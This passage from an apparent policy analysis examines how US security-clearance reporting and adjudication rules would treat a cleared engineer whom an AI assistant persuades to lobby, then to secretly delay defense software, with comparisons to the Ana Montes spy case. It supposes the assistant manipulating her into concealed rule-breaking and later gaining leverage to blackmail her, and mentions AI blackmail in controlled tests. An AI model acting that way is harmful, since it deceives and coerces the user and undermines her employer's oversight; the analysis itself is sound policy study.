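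### Seeking information and seeking action

The elicitation clause covers attempts "to obtain" protected information. The engineer's assistant asks for a letter, then a delay, then silence, none of which is information.

The clause is better read narrowly, so that exploitation, blackmail and coercion, like enticement, are reportable only when they aim at information. It could perhaps be read more widely, with only "enticement" needing that aim. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, a checklist for contractors, gives some support to the wider reading because it lists the five words without mentioning information. A holder who had only the checklist would probably report any attempt to coerce her. But the checklist abbreviates SEAD 3, which repeats the full phrase in its appendix. The details to include in such a report, according to the appendix, are the dates, the individuals involved,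 the method of contact, the electronic address and the "type of information being sought".

SEAD 3 also applies to people in sensitive positions who never handle classified information. A recruiter who approached one of them would be more likely to want an action than a document. But if the recruiter is American, people in these positions have the same reporting duty as those who handle classified information, and that duty covers only attempts to obtain information.

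Clearance holders must report unofficial contact with a foreign intelligence entity, whatever it wants. The definition of such an entity includes those that try to influence US policy or disrupt US systems. Holders must therefore report a request for secrets from anyone, but they must report a request for some other action only if they know or suspect that a foreign intelligence entity is involved, or if the request comes from a foreign national with whom they already have a reportable tie.

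Requiring clearance holders to tell the government about every request to act would intrude on ordinary politics, since people ask them to sign petitions, join strikes and write to legislators. It would also produce the flood of reports that Bigley feared. These are good reasons to exempt the request for a letter at step 2, but not the request at step 3, where the assistant asks the engineer to neglect her duty and hide it. A rule could distinguish a request to secretly break workplace rules from a request to write a letter, but neither SEAD 3 nor section 117.8 does.

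Even the stricter rules of individual agencies tend to cover only attempts to gain access. The NRC requires clearance holders to report contact with "persons, including foreign nationals" who seek unauthorized access to classified information, and efforts by any individual to obtain nuclear material. The conduct they must report in colleagues is broader and includes sabotage, so they would have to report a colleague who committed sabotage at a stranger's request, but not the stranger.

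### Recognizing an approach

All these duties depend on the holder noticing what is happening. SEAD 3 requires her to be aware of the risks of foreign intelligence operations and terrorist activities directed against her, but not of other kinds of approach. The 1993 summary describes recruitment as the result of long assessment and planning, and optimistically suggests that by the time of the request the target "is probably aware that a dubious relationship is developing".

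That may often be true of approaches by foreign officers, where the holder has a clue. The technician in Noel's case reported his Chinese acquaintance nine days after they met, although nothing suspicious had happened, because he knew that she was Chinese and that the rules covered her. The engineer has no such clue. She is using a popular kind of product at home, and at step 1 it has only argued with her about public safety. The request for silence at step 3 ought to alarm her, but by then she agrees with the assistant and thinks she is preventing an accident, so she is unlikely to describe herself as the target of exploitation.

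The forms also slightly discourage holders from reporting conversations with an AI assistant. To report a foreign contact, a holder gives the person's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the relationship, and how long and how often the two have been in touch. An assistant has a product name but no citizenship or occupation. A holder could still file a report, since SEAD 3 requires these details only "as available and applicable". But a holder who was unsure whether to report her conversations would probably conclude from the form that she didn't need to.

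### The contact questions applied to the engineer

The table applies the duties in SEAD 3, the DCSA letter and section 117.8 to the test case as a series of questions. It assumes that the engineer has told her correspondent private things over the months, as people in long conversations usually do.

| Question | Assistant run by a US company | Assistant secretly run by a foreign service | Human of unknown nationality | US campaign group |
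|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity? | No | Not until she suspects it | Not unless she suspects it | No, on the sounder reading |
| Does she have close, continuing ties to a known foreign national? | No | No | No | Only if she is close to a member she knows to be foreign |
| Does she know the name and foreign nationality of the other party? | No | No | No | Only in the same case |
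| Has she given out private personal information? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the contact recur? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has anyone tried to obtain protected information from her? | No | No | No | No |
| Has an individual tried to elicit any other information from her? | No | Possibly, through the assistant | Yes, if he asked about her work | Yes, if a member asked about her work |
| Does her conduct raise doubts about her eligibility? | At step 3 | At step 3 | At step 3 | At step 3 |

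In the main version, the engineer meets DCSA's criteria on private information and recurring contact, which measure how exposed she is. She does not meet the required criterion on name and nationality, so she has nothing to report. Her security officer could read every word of the conversations at steps 1 and 2 without finding a breach of any reporting rule.

The version with the hidden foreign service comes out almost the same as the main version under SEAD 3, whereas under Guideline B the foreign service made the contact serious from step 1, provided that US counterintelligence found out. SEAD 3 gives the engineer no reason to help counterintelligence find out, because her duties depend on what she knows or suspects, and she sees the same words on her screen in both versions. She has also not failed to report an association "when required", so condition 7(c) would not count against her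 later. Her duty to report begins on the day she suspects the truth, and silence after that would be a violation.

If her correspondent is a human of unknown nationality, ODNI's advice about conferences implies that she should find out his citizenship after months of close contact. If he tells her he is Canadian, she must report him. If he is a Russian officer who claims to be from Texas, and she believes him, she has no duty to report him as a foreign contact. But section 117.8 covers efforts by any individual to elicit information from her, so his questions about her work can still be reportable even if he gives a false name or nationality.

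The same clause would apply to a member of the campaign group who questioned her about her work, but not to one who only handed her a draft letter. It probably does not apply to the assistant in the main version, even if the assistant asked her what she was working on, because software is not an "individual". A security officer might read that word broadly, or argue that the company's staff were eliciting information through their product. But the company sells the same assistant to everybody, and nobody there has singled her out.

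At step 3, the recruiter's identity no longer matters. If a colleague realizes that she held back the software change on purpose, the colleague must report it under F.3.g, and probably also as unwillingness to comply with rules. Her employer must pass adverse information about her to DCSA, although it is not allowed to act on "rumor or innuendo". It must also write to the FBI about "actual, probable, or possible" sabotage at any of its locations, and a deliberate, concealed delay to defense software might well qualify. None of these reports has to explain why she did it. The appendix to SEAD 3 has detailed entries for foreign bank accounts, adoptions and elections, but none for a colleague's conduct, so it has no place to record who gave her the idea.

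## The criteria on money, blackmail and personal conduct

Besides foreign ties, adjudicators examine a clearance holder's debts, secrets and behavior at work. The recruiter's identity seldom matters for these criteria. An unpaid loan is a concern even if no spy has noticed it, and breaking computer rules counts against the holder no matter who suggested it. Of the thirteen criteria, these should be the most likely to cover recruitment by an American or an AI system.

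The criteria on money, blackmail and personal conduct are fairly good at catching a recruiter that pays or threatens. If the recruiter relies on persuasion, they are of little use until the clearance holder breaks a rule, and sometimes not even then. The best real test of this is the career of Ana Montes, an American analyst who spied for Cuba without a salary.

### Debt and unexplained money

In the text of SEAD 4 that the Department of Energy reprinted, Guideline F, Financial Considerations, gives three reasons for concern. A person who does not pay her debts may lack self-control or respect for rules. A person deep in debt may be tempted to raise money illegally. A person who is richer than her known income allows may already have raised money illegally, and the guideline mentions espionage as a possible source.

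Most of the nine disqualifying conditions concern having too little money or handling it badly: unpaid debts, persistent overspending, unfiled tax returns, fraud, and borrowing to gamble. Only 19(g), on "unexplained affluence", concerns having too much. An adjudicator may infer such affluence from a style of living, a rise in net worth, or money transfers that do not fit the person's known legal income. Financial problems caused by bad luck, such as a lost job, a medical emergency or a divorce, can be mitigated if the person acted responsibly. Affluence is no longer a concern if it came from a legal source.

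That last condition would help a domestic recruiter. A foreign intelligence service has to hide its payments because a salary from a foreign government would itself be disqualifying. A US company could openly pay the engineer a modest consulting fee and report it to the tax authorities, which would explain the money.

Besides requiring holders to report a colleague's unexplained wealth or heavy debt, SEAD 3, published as the Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information*, sets out what they must report about their own money:

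- Holders of Secret or Confidential access must report their own bankruptcy, and any debt more than 120 days overdue.
- Holders of Top Secret access must report "financial anomalies". These include bankruptcy, overdue debts on the same terms, garnishment, and any unusual infusion of assets of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance or winnings.

The holder has to report the type of anomaly, its dollar value and the reason for it. Under SEAD 3, someone with only Secret access who came into $50,000 would not have to report it, but a colleague who noticed that person's new car and could not explain how they afforded it would have to report that.

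The directive does not specify whether to add up smaller sums. Payments of $900 a month come to $10,800 in a year, but each is below the threshold. The list of anomalies is open-ended, so a cautious holder would report the payments anyway. A holder with something to hide would not report payments of any size, so the threshold is probably most useful later, when investigators can prove that she received the money and did not report it but cannot prove what it was for.

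Even large payments can go unnoticed for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, reportedly took up to $2.5 million over nine years before his arrest in 1994, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), a study of the Montes case. Robert Hanssen of the FBI received more than $600,000 in three periods spread over more than 20 years. Continuous vetting should find such money sooner.

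### Secrets that someone could use

Guidelines D and E are the main criteria that address blackmail. Guideline D, Sexual Behavior, covers conduct that is criminal, compulsive or indiscreet, or that leaves a person open to coercion, exploitation or duress, including conduct by electronic or written transmission. A clearance holder can mitigate the concern by showing that the behavior is private, consensual and discreet, or that nobody could use it against her any longer. An affair is therefore less of a concern if her husband knows about it.

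Condition 16(e) of Guideline E, Personal Conduct, covers any conduct, or concealment of conduct, that makes a person vulnerable to exploitation, manipulation or duress by a foreign intelligence entity "or other individual or group". Unlike Guideline B, it is therefore not limited to foreign actors. The individual or group could be a former husband, a criminal gang or a US campaign group.

Software is probably not an "individual" here, as in the reporting rules, but this hardly matters because the condition concerns a weakness in the holder. An adjudicator does not need to find anyone who is exploiting it. Suppose the engineer had confessed an old crime to the assistant. She would be vulnerable to the company's staff, to a hacker who stole the records of her conversations, and to anybody they told. She may also be vulnerable to the assistant itself, since AI models have threatened blackmail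 in controlled tests, but the adjudicator could rule against her without deciding whether she is.

Condition 16(e) also covers vulnerability to manipulation, but only when the vulnerability comes from her own conduct or from hiding it. "Manipulation" is a fair description of what the assistant does. However, all the condition's examples are of conduct that would damage her standing or break a law, and being open to an argument about public safety is not conduct of this kind.

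The criteria also treat people who were threatened more leniently than people who were persuaded. Under Guideline J, Criminal Conduct, it is mitigating if someone pressured or coerced the person into the act and the pressure has ended. There is no equivalent condition for someone who was persuaded. This difference is defensible, because a threat can end, while a persuaded person may still hold the same belief at the next opportunity.

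### Conduct judged without regard to the recruiter

Guideline E is also the general rule against dishonesty and bad judgment. A person who refuses to give investigators "full, frank, and truthful answers" will normally lose her clearance. Other conditions cover false statements on a security form, concealing relevant facts from an employer, and breaking a written commitment that the employer required. Noel denied the technician a clearance partly under this guideline.

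Two conditions in Guideline E let an adjudicator combine facts that would not be enough separately. Condition 16(c) applies to problems that fall under several guidelines. Condition 16(d) applies to credible adverse information that no other guideline explicitly covers. Combined with everything else in the file, this information may support a finding of untrustworthiness, poor judgment or unwillingness to follow rules. The examples in 16(d) include leaking a company's proprietary information, disruptive behavior, a pattern of rule violations, and serious misuse of an employer's time.

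An adjudicator who wanted to act on a new kind of influence would naturally start with 16(d), because its list of examples is not complete. But 16(d) still requires adverse information. A changed opinion and a lawful letter are not adverse, and an otherwise clean record does not make them so. An adjudicator who relied on 16(d) on those facts alone would be penalizing the opinion.

Guideline K, Handling Protected Information, covers disclosing protected information to anyone unauthorized, storing it in the wrong place, working on it with unauthorized equipment, and looking at it without a need to know. The information can be proprietary or sensitive as well as classified, and negligent breaches count. An engineer who pasted a contractor's proprietary code into an AI assistant at home would breach the guideline even if the assistant had not asked for the code and only helped her tidy it.

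Guideline M, Use of Information Technology, applies the same approach to computer systems. It covers unauthorized entry, modification, manipulation and use, as well as any misuse that damages national security. One mitigating condition covers minor misuse done only for organizational efficiency. The guideline has no similar condition for misuse meant to protect the public.

Guideline L, Outside Activities, is the only one of these criteria that would apply to an American recruiter before the clearance holder had done anything wrong. It covers employment or service, "whether compensated or volunteer", for foreign governments and foreign nationals. Under 37(a)(4) it also covers service for any "foreign, domestic, or international organization or person" that analyzes, discusses or publishes material on intelligence, defense, foreign affairs or protected technology, which includes unpaid work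 for a US think tank in those fields.

Guideline L has limits. Its general concern is again about information, because it covers conflicts with the holder's security responsibilities that could increase the risk of unauthorized disclosure. The remedy is also mild, since a security office can review the activity and find no conflict, or the holder can stop when told to.

### Ana Montes, a spy who was not in it for the money

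Montes worked for the US government for 22 years, the last 16 as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, Cuba recruited her through a fellow student at Johns Hopkins University. In the summer of 1984 she was a graduate student there and a paralegal at the Justice Department, and she was angry about US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The fellow student, who was working for Cuban intelligence, asked whether she would meet some friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. That December she had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence official and agreed at once to help. She made a secret trip to Cuba in March 1985 and started at the DIA in September.

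She told her debriefers after her arrest that she would have refused any offer of payment. She felt that she worked with the Cubans, not for them, and that her moral obligation came before the law. After Nicaragua's 1990 election removed her original reason for spying, the risk of a US invasion of Cuba gave her a new reason to continue.

A review of Ana Montes's finances under Guideline F would probably have found little of concern. She owned one modest condominium and lived frugally. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found no credible evidence of payments close to those that Ames and Hanssen received. The known payments appear to have been small and went toward her graduate school debt, a laptop and radio equipment. When the DIA reinvestigated her in 1991, the interview covered her finances, and she stated on her questionnaire that she had paid what she owed Johns Hopkins.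 If Cuban money cleared that debt, the one payment that affected her financial record improved it. Under the present Guideline F, repaying creditors counts in a person's favor.

The present $10,000 rule would have done little better. It did not exist then, and it relies on the holder to report herself.

Guideline E works somewhat better in this case, because investigators did catch her lying, though nothing about the lie suggested a link to Cuba. She admitted in 1991 that she had misdated an incident, apparently of drug use, when she applied to the DIA. She had placed it in 1979, but it happened in 1982, when she was already a federal employee. Two days later she volunteered another incident, from a year of study in Spain. The reviewer noted her tendency to "twist the truth" but thought action against her unlikely, because the deception was six years old. The agency renewed her access. An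 adjudicator could easily do the same under SEAD 4, which allows for the passage of time.

Montes broke what are now Guidelines K and M throughout her career, and vetting never detected it. The FBI said she took no documents or files home, CNN (2016) reported. She memorized details at her desk, typed them up on her own laptop in the evening, and copied them to encrypted discs for her handlers. She assumed the DIA could trace what its employees looked up, so she searched only for topics she could explain as part of her job. Because her job gave her a need to know this material, a rule against viewing material without one could not have exposed her.

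Suspicion from colleagues did not help either. One Justice Department official had suggested she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. In 1996 a DIA employee raised a concern, but a security review found too little to pursue. She also passed a polygraph. In 1992 she requested her own security file under the Privacy Act, photographed the investigative reports in it and gave them to the Cubans.

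The laptop eventually led investigators to her, although they took years to make the connection, according to ClearanceJobs. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. Axios' *U.S. releases top Cuba spy from prison after 20 years* (2023) reports that she admitted revealing the identities of four US undercover agents, among other secrets, and left prison in January 2023. A Defense Department counterintelligence official told the inspector general's team that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

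### Whether it is enough to judge conduct

There is a good argument that such criteria are sufficient. A recruiter that pays has to move money, and the recruit has to do something with it. A recruiter that uses threats needs a secret to hold over her, and both guidelines on blackmail lead investigators to look for such secrets in advance. This works the same way whether the recruiter is a foreign officer, a gang or a program. A recruiter that relies only on conviction gives investigators no money or secret to find, but the recruit does no harm until she acts, and if the act breaks a rule, the conduct criteria apply. On this view, vetting people for their susceptibility to arguments would be useless as well as offensive, since every good engineer can be persuaded of something.

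The Montes case is a problem for the last part of this argument. She broke rules for 16 years while receiving excellent job ratings, and the criteria had no effect because nobody saw her do it. Criteria about conduct work only as well as the methods for detecting it, and those methods are weakest against a careful person who is good at her job, not short of money and not afraid of exposure.

One case proves little, and this one was chosen because Montes evaded detection for so long. The foreign criteria also applied to her from the start because she worked for Cuba, and her secret travel and regular meetings with handlers gave investigators more to find than her bank account did. But this makes the case more worrying when the recruiter is a domestic AI. Montes met her handlers every two or three weeks in restaurants near Washington's subway stations and needed special equipment to communicate,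 while the engineer in the test case needs only her ordinary computer and the kind of account that millions of other people might have.

Unlike the Cubans, an AI assistant leaves a written record of every conversation, if the company keeps it. Investigators who already suspected the engineer could probably obtain that record through legal process. Continuous vetting would not lead them to it, because it does not search conversations with software.

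### The engineer under these criteria

The table gives the result for the main version of the test case, in which a US company runs the assistant. It assumes she has told the assistant private things but nothing criminal, scandalous or protected.

| Criterion | Step 1: the assistant persuades her | Step 2: she writes to a legislator | Step 3: she delays the change and hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
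| D, sexual behavior | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| E, openness to pressure (16(e)) | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| E, dishonesty and rule-breaking | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| E, residual clause (16(d)) | Nothing | Nothing | Only if no other condition fits |
| F, money | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| K, protected information | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| L, outside activities | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
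| M, information technology | Nothing | Nothing | Probably |

At step 3, her clearest breach is concealing a relevant fact from her employer. It is less clear that Guideline M applies, because most of its conditions describe actions taken on a system, and she failed to take one. An adjudicator could still rely on the guideline's general concern about failure to follow information technology procedures. If she altered a schedule or log to hide the delay, the adjudicator could also rely on the condition about unauthorized manipulation.

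Her good intentions would count for little, because none of the seven mitigating conditions in Guideline E excuses a person for meaning well. One excuses an omission that resulted from advice by a lawyer or by someone with a professional duty to advise on security processes, but an assistant that told her to say nothing is neither. Her best chance would be to correct the record before anyone confronted her. If an investigator asked about the delay and she lied, she would almost certainly lose the clearance for the lie alone.

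Step 3 also makes her vulnerable to blackmail for the first time, so 16(e) applies from then on. There is now a written record of a cleared engineer agreeing to hold back defense software, and anyone with access to it can threaten to reveal it. The assistant began by persuading her and now has the means to coerce her, though it did not plan this. If it then threatened to expose her unless she delayed another change, SEAD 3 would probably not require her to report the threat, because the assistant would not be seeking information.

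Only Guideline L depends on who the recruiter is. If a foreign intelligence service secretly runs the assistant, her letter might count as unpaid service to a foreign government. It would be harsh to hold this against her if she did not know, and she could mitigate it by stopping once she found out. If she were writing to a human of unknown nationality instead, 37(a)(4) could apply whatever his nationality, provided that he analyzed or published material on defense and she was helping him do it.

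A US campaign group that publishes on military software fits 37(a)(4) best. One letter sent at its request is hardly "service", but regular volunteer work would be, and if the group opposed a program that she maintained, her security officer would have reason to see a conflict. At step 2, before she had broken any rule, he could ask her to stop volunteering. He could not use this ground in the main version, even if the assistant discussed defense with her every night and drafted the letter, because she is a customer of the company that runs the assistant and does no work for the company.

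## The allegiance criterion and the evidence behind it

Guideline A, Allegiance to the United States, is the only one of the thirteen criteria that addresses the causes a clearance holder supports. It can apply without a foreign party, money or a guilty secret, which makes it the most relevant criterion for a recruiter who offers a cause. However, its conditions all depend on violence or illegality, so they don't cover a recruiter with a lawful cause until it proposes something unlawful. There is also little evidence that Guideline A, or any other criterion, identifies the people who will later betray their trust. A 2009 review for the intelligence community looked for such evidence and found almost none.

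### The three conditions

The guideline concedes at the start that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. In the text that the Department of Energy reprinted, three conditions may disqualify a person:

- 4(a): taking part in sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States, or supporting, advocating or training for such acts;
- 4(b): association or sympathy with persons who are committing or attempting any of these acts;
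- 4(c): association or sympathy with persons or organizations that advocate, threaten or use force, or "any other illegal or unconstitutional means", for one of four purposes. These are to overthrow or influence a federal, state or local government, to stop officials from doing their duties, to take revenge for perceived wrongs by a government, and to stop other people from exercising their rights.

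None of the three conditions contains the word "foreign". Sympathy is enough to meet 4(b) and 4(c). A clearance holder can therefore lose her clearance under Guideline A for siding with people who plant bombs, even if she has never helped them, whereas the personal conduct criterion applies only if she has done or concealed something.

SEAD 4 does not define allegiance. ODNI discussed the word in a synthesis of the 2009 review and a series of expert workshops. Presidents had demanded loyalty of government employees since Truman's 1947 order, but none of the three main orders defined loyalty. In 1994 "allegiance" replaced "loyalty" in the guideline's title. ODNI defended the change by arguing that a person can be loyal to a spouse, a sports team or a brand of soda, but owes allegiance only to a government.

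Under that definition, the "conflicting allegiances" that Executive Order 12968 forbids could not include allegiance to a domestic cause, although the phrase, read plainly, would. However, the synthesis does not use the definition consistently. It paraphrases the phrase as "conflicting loyalties" and argues that anything that seriously calls into question a person's willingness to honor her obligations to the United States raises an allegiance concern. On this broader view, a cause would become relevant once it led her to neglect those obligations.

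### Why a benign cause escapes

Conditions 4(b) and 4(c) depend on the means a movement uses, not on whether its goal is sensible. A group that advocated breaking into government offices to get safer government software would fall under 4(c), while a group that only circulated petitions for a foolish goal would not.

At step 1 of the test case, the engineer comes to share a worry about public safety. Nobody has proposed anything illegal, so there is no unlawful aim for her to sympathize with. At step 2 she writes to a legislator. Influencing the government is one of the purposes in 4(c), but a letter is a lawful means. The conditions also require sympathy with "persons" or "organizations", and the assistant is neither. Even so, Guideline A would not apply at these two steps if the recruiter were the campaign group, which is an organization, or the correspondent of unknown nationality, who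 is a person.

Lawful causes rightly do not count under the allegiance criterion. If they did, a clearance holder could lose her job for joining a union or a church that disagreed with the government. The synthesis acknowledges that the abuses of past loyalty oaths and hearings may still discredit the word "loyalty".

Guideline A is also lenient toward people whom a movement has misled. Its mitigating conditions include not knowing of the unlawful aims and cutting ties on learning of them, brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest, and involvement that happened long ago or in unusual circumstances. If the engineer refused the request at step 3 and ended the conversations, even an adjudicator who thought the recruiter's aims had been unlawful from the start would have to weigh her ignorance and prompt departure in her favor.

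The leniency is fair, but it helps a patient recruiter. If the recruiter reveals nothing unlawful until the last step, the clearance holder has no reason to quit before then, and by that time she may no longer want to leave.

ODNI's synthesis treats charities as a special case because some hostile organizations run real hospitals and orphanages to win support for their wider aims. Other charities exist only to raise money for such organizations. The synthesis therefore questions whether taking part only in the good works should excuse a person. SEAD 4 accepts humanitarian involvement as mitigating if US law permits it. This discussion assumes that somebody hostile is behind the charity, so it does not address causes that are what they appear to be.

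### Whether the delayed software change is sabotage

Condition 4(a) concerns the holder's own acts, so it does not matter who or what suggested them. If the delayed software change at step 3 is sabotage, Guideline A applies to the engineer in every version of the test case.

There is a reasonable argument that the engineer's conduct is sabotage. SEAD 4 defines eight terms, but sabotage is not one of them, so an adjudicator would start from ordinary usage, which covers deliberate obstruction as well as breaking things. The engineer obstructs work on defense software and hides what she is doing. Her employer may already have to report the delay to the FBI as "possible" sabotage. An adjudicator does not have to prove a crime, and any doubt counts against the engineer.

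A person can be disqualified under Guideline A without having leaked anything. According to ODNI's synthesis, the acts it lists are disqualifying because they are themselves the harm that vetting exists to prevent. Its example is a terrorist whose scruples would keep him from ever revealing a secret, but who is still unfit for a clearance.

But the argument probably fails for an ordinary software change. The act must be "against the United States", and the engineer believes she is making a US system safer. Good intentions alone would not settle this, since Ana Montes also thought she was doing right. But unlike the engineer, Montes knew she was helping a foreign government against her own. The other acts on the list, espionage, treason, terrorism and sedition, are all grave, and the synthesis describes the acts under Guideline A as "extreme and unambiguously related to national security",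 a description that does not fit one late software change.

Whether the engineer's delay was sabotage depends largely on what the change was for. If the change repaired a known fault in a weapon's controls, and she knew that soldiers would go without the repair, the delay would be hard to call anything else. It would be absurd to call it sabotage if the change rearranged a menu. Adjudicators also have little reason to stretch the term, because concealment from an employer is already enough to revoke her clearance under Guideline E.

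So in the main version, Guideline A produces nothing at steps 1 and 2, and probably nothing at step 3 unless the change was important to the safety or working of a defense system. The variants differ in these ways:

- If a foreign service secretly runs the assistant, the engineer has been associating with its officers from the first conversation. Condition 4(b) arguably applies if they are engaged in espionage or sabotage, but at steps 1 and 2 she can rely on her ignorance if she leaves when she learns the truth.
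- If the recruiter is a human of unknown nationality, and the delay is serious enough to be sabotage, then he is attempting sabotage by asking for it. Her association with him counts under 4(b), wherever he comes from.
- If the recruiter is the campaign group, the same reasoning applies to the members who made the request. If the group makes a practice of such requests, 4(c) could apply as well, provided that the practice is illegal and does not merely break workplace rules.

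In the last two variants, she could not claim to have cut her ties when she learned of the unlawful aim, because she learned of it from the request and then complied.

### How the 2009 review worked

Sabotage is reason enough to refuse a clearance, but refusing one to a person who only sympathizes with saboteurs calls for some evidence that sympathizers are dangerous. ODNI (2009), written mainly by the consulting firm EASI Consult, examined the social science behind Guidelines A, B, C and L, which the reviewers called the "national conflict" guidelines. They used the 2005 version of the criteria, whose conditions closely resemble the present ones. They judged that every condition in Guideline A had a policy justification, but that the conditions on association and sympathy also needed evidence.

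The reviewers graded evidence at three levels. Level 1 evidence links the facts that investigators gather to actual security violations. Level 2 links those facts to psychological traits that may underlie violations. Level 3 helps explain the behavior more generally. Almost nobody had studied security violations directly, so they drew on research into academic cheating, speeding, heavy drinking, misconduct at work, and employees' loyalty to their firms.

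For Guideline A, the only Level 1 evidence was a set of case studies of spies, and the reviewers found no Level 2 evidence. For Level 3, they relied on the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, people's actions follow mainly from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have over it. In one study of student dishonesty, dishonest behavior had a correlation of 0.52 with intention and 0.44 with perceived control. Two studies also found that students who felt a moral obligation not to cheat were less likely to intend to cheat.

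Past behavior has a smaller place in the theory. It predicts future behavior well if the act is a habit, or if neither the person nor her circumstances have changed. This fits poorly with a criterion that deals almost entirely with past acts and associations. The engineer's clean record dates from before the assistant changed her mind, so on this theory it is a poor guide to what she will do. The sense of moral obligation that kept students honest might even push her toward the delay, since she thinks it will prevent an accident.

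### Herbig's counts of spies

The case studies came mainly from Katherine Herbig, who published an analysis in 2008 of Americans caught spying since 1947. Among the 37 spies from 1990 to 2007, 46 percent showed allegiance to a "separate country or cause", compared with 21 percent before 1990. By contrast, in a sample of 1,084 background investigations of applicants, none raised a significant issue under Guideline A.

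Foreign ties show a similar gap between the spies and the applicants. Of the 37 spies, 51 percent had foreign business or professional connections and 49 percent had foreign cultural ties. Herbig's tables give conflicting figures for foreign relatives and close friends, 58 percent of the spies in one and 41 percent in another. Among the applicants, 7.6 percent raised an important issue under Guideline B, and fewer than 2 percent raised any issue under Guideline C. Divided loyalties were a motive for 29 of the 37 spies, and the sole motive for 8 of them.

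ODNI's reviewers rightly declined to conclude from these figures that Guideline A could have kept out nearly half of the spies.

The first problem is that there was no control group. To know whether a sign predicts spying, a researcher has to know how often it appears in similar people in similar jobs who did not spy. The 1,084 applicants are a poor substitute because investigators screened them when they applied, whereas the authorities examined the spies' lives after catching them. The reviewers knew of only one study that compared caught spies with matched non-spies, a 2003 dissertation by T. Thompson. It covered drugs, alcohol, money, crime and emotional problems, but not allegiance.

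Herbig's analysis also does not make clear whether the spies showed another allegiance when they applied for their clearances or only years later. In about a third of espionage cases, a critical event, often a bad experience at work, seems to have started the move toward spying, and no investigation at the time of hiring could have found that. The comparison is partly circular as well, because espionage is itself a condition under Guideline A, so a caught spy will nearly always look disloyal in retrospect.

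The reviewers thought Guideline A might be more useful for people who already hold clearances. Checks on their allegiance might have exposed as many as 46 percent of the spies. But the value of these checks also depends on how many loyal people they would wrongly flag.

The usefulness of an allegiance check depends heavily on how often it flags loyal people. Herbig estimated that fewer than 50 Americans were spying in any one year from 1950 to 2007. Suppose that a million people hold clearances, that 50 of them are spies, and that a check exposes 46 percent of the spies, or 23. None of the 1,084 applicants was found to have an allegiance issue, but by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size), the true rate among loyal people could still be as high as about 0.28 percent. At that rate the check would also flag nearly 2,800 loyal people, and fewer than one in a hundred of those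 flagged would be a spy. If the true rate were one in 10,000, nearly one in five of those flagged would be a spy. The reviewers had no measurement of the rate among clearance holders.

Herbig's category is also less useful for assessing a recruiter with no government behind it, because it combines countries and causes. The 46 percent therefore does not show how many spies, if any, acted for a cause alone. Her figures on recruitment are more helpful, and they show that only about a third of the spies began after someone recruited them. A foreign intelligence service recruited eight, acquaintances recruited four, and a relative recruited one. The other two thirds started without a recruiter, so a conviction or a grievance can motivate spying without one. The counts end in 2007, well before clearance holders could talk to AI assistants.

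### Whether the other criteria do better

The literature on the remaining criteria was only a little stronger. ODNI's synthesis gives the shortage of Level 1 evidence as the main finding of the literature review, although the project as a whole judged the guidelines sound in structure and content. Guideline F was among the better supported, with evidence for the general conclusion that financial trouble precedes security violations, both because it creates a motive and because it tends to go with traits such as poor self-control. For crime, the reviewers found that past offenses predict misconduct at work, but they had no direct evidence of the size of the effect on security violations.

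According to the synthesis, an indicator can be justified by statistics, accumulated experience, or a self-evident argument. The synthesis relied on the other two where statistics were unavailable. Experience is weak support here because adjudicators rarely learn how their decisions turn out. One outside expert said at a workshop that adjudicators need constant feedback but do not get it because so few people spy.

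The high approval rate limits what the criteria can do even if they are valid. The 2009 reviewers estimated that the government would have to reject at least 25 to 35 percent of applicants before vetting noticeably raised the reliability and judgment of cleared staff. It currently approves 98 percent. Vetting can still keep out a few dangerous people, but a favorable decision is weak evidence of how the engineer would respond to a persuasive assistant.

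ODNI's reviewers recommended comparing caught spies with matched non-spies who had also held clearances, using the records of how adjudicators had assessed both groups. This would supply the missing control group and show which signs were visible at the time.

### Identity and divided loyalties

The reviewers could not show that the criteria predict betrayal, but they did reach a view about which attachments matter most. They distinguished ties that are part of a person's sense of who she is from ties based on what she gets in return, such as money or status. Identity-based ties are stronger, more stable and less dependent on circumstances. For example, employees who identify with their firm are less likely to plan to leave it.

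The evidence on nationality was much less direct. In surveys of naturalized Latino citizens, 86 percent of those with only US citizenship had voted, compared with 73 percent of dual citizens, who were also less likely to describe themselves as American. The reviewers took this as a sign of weaker national identity and therefore of somewhat higher risk. But the surveys measured civic life, not betrayal, and an outside expert at the later workshops said that dual citizenship had never played a role in an espionage case.

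It is unclear where a cause fits in this scheme. The reviewers supported their ranking by citing Herbig's finding that spies, especially recent ones, were more often motivated by ideology than by money. But they advised adjudicators to give identity more weight than "ideological attachment" and "political attachment". If ideology motivated more spies than money did, that is a reason to take it seriously in its own right. The signs of identity they suggested include joining a group, following its rituals, using its language and marrying within it. The engineer has accepted an argument but has done none of these things.

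The reviewers also challenged an assumption behind the foreign criteria, that a person with two loyalties must feel torn between them. A study of more than 5,000 immigrant adolescents in 13 countries found that correlations between ethnic and national identity ranged from 0.32 to −0.28, with many near zero. A strong attachment to one country therefore does not imply a weak attachment to another. Workers can also be loyal to both their union and their employer while the two cooperate, but they feel forced to choose once relations turn hostile.

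People manage several identities in different ways. Some blend them, some let one dominate, and some switch between them depending on the situation. The reviewers considered switching the most troublesome for adjudicators. Others merge their identities into a wider one and see themselves as citizens of the world, guided by moral norms that apply to everyone. Such a person will act in US interests as long as those interests agree with her norms, and may be a greater risk when she thinks they do not.

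That is the closest the review comes to describing someone like the engineer. She is not an immigrant and has no second country, but she too would act on a moral view she puts above her duties at work. The reviewers attributed this outlook to migration and globalization and did not consider that a recruiter might cultivate it on purpose.

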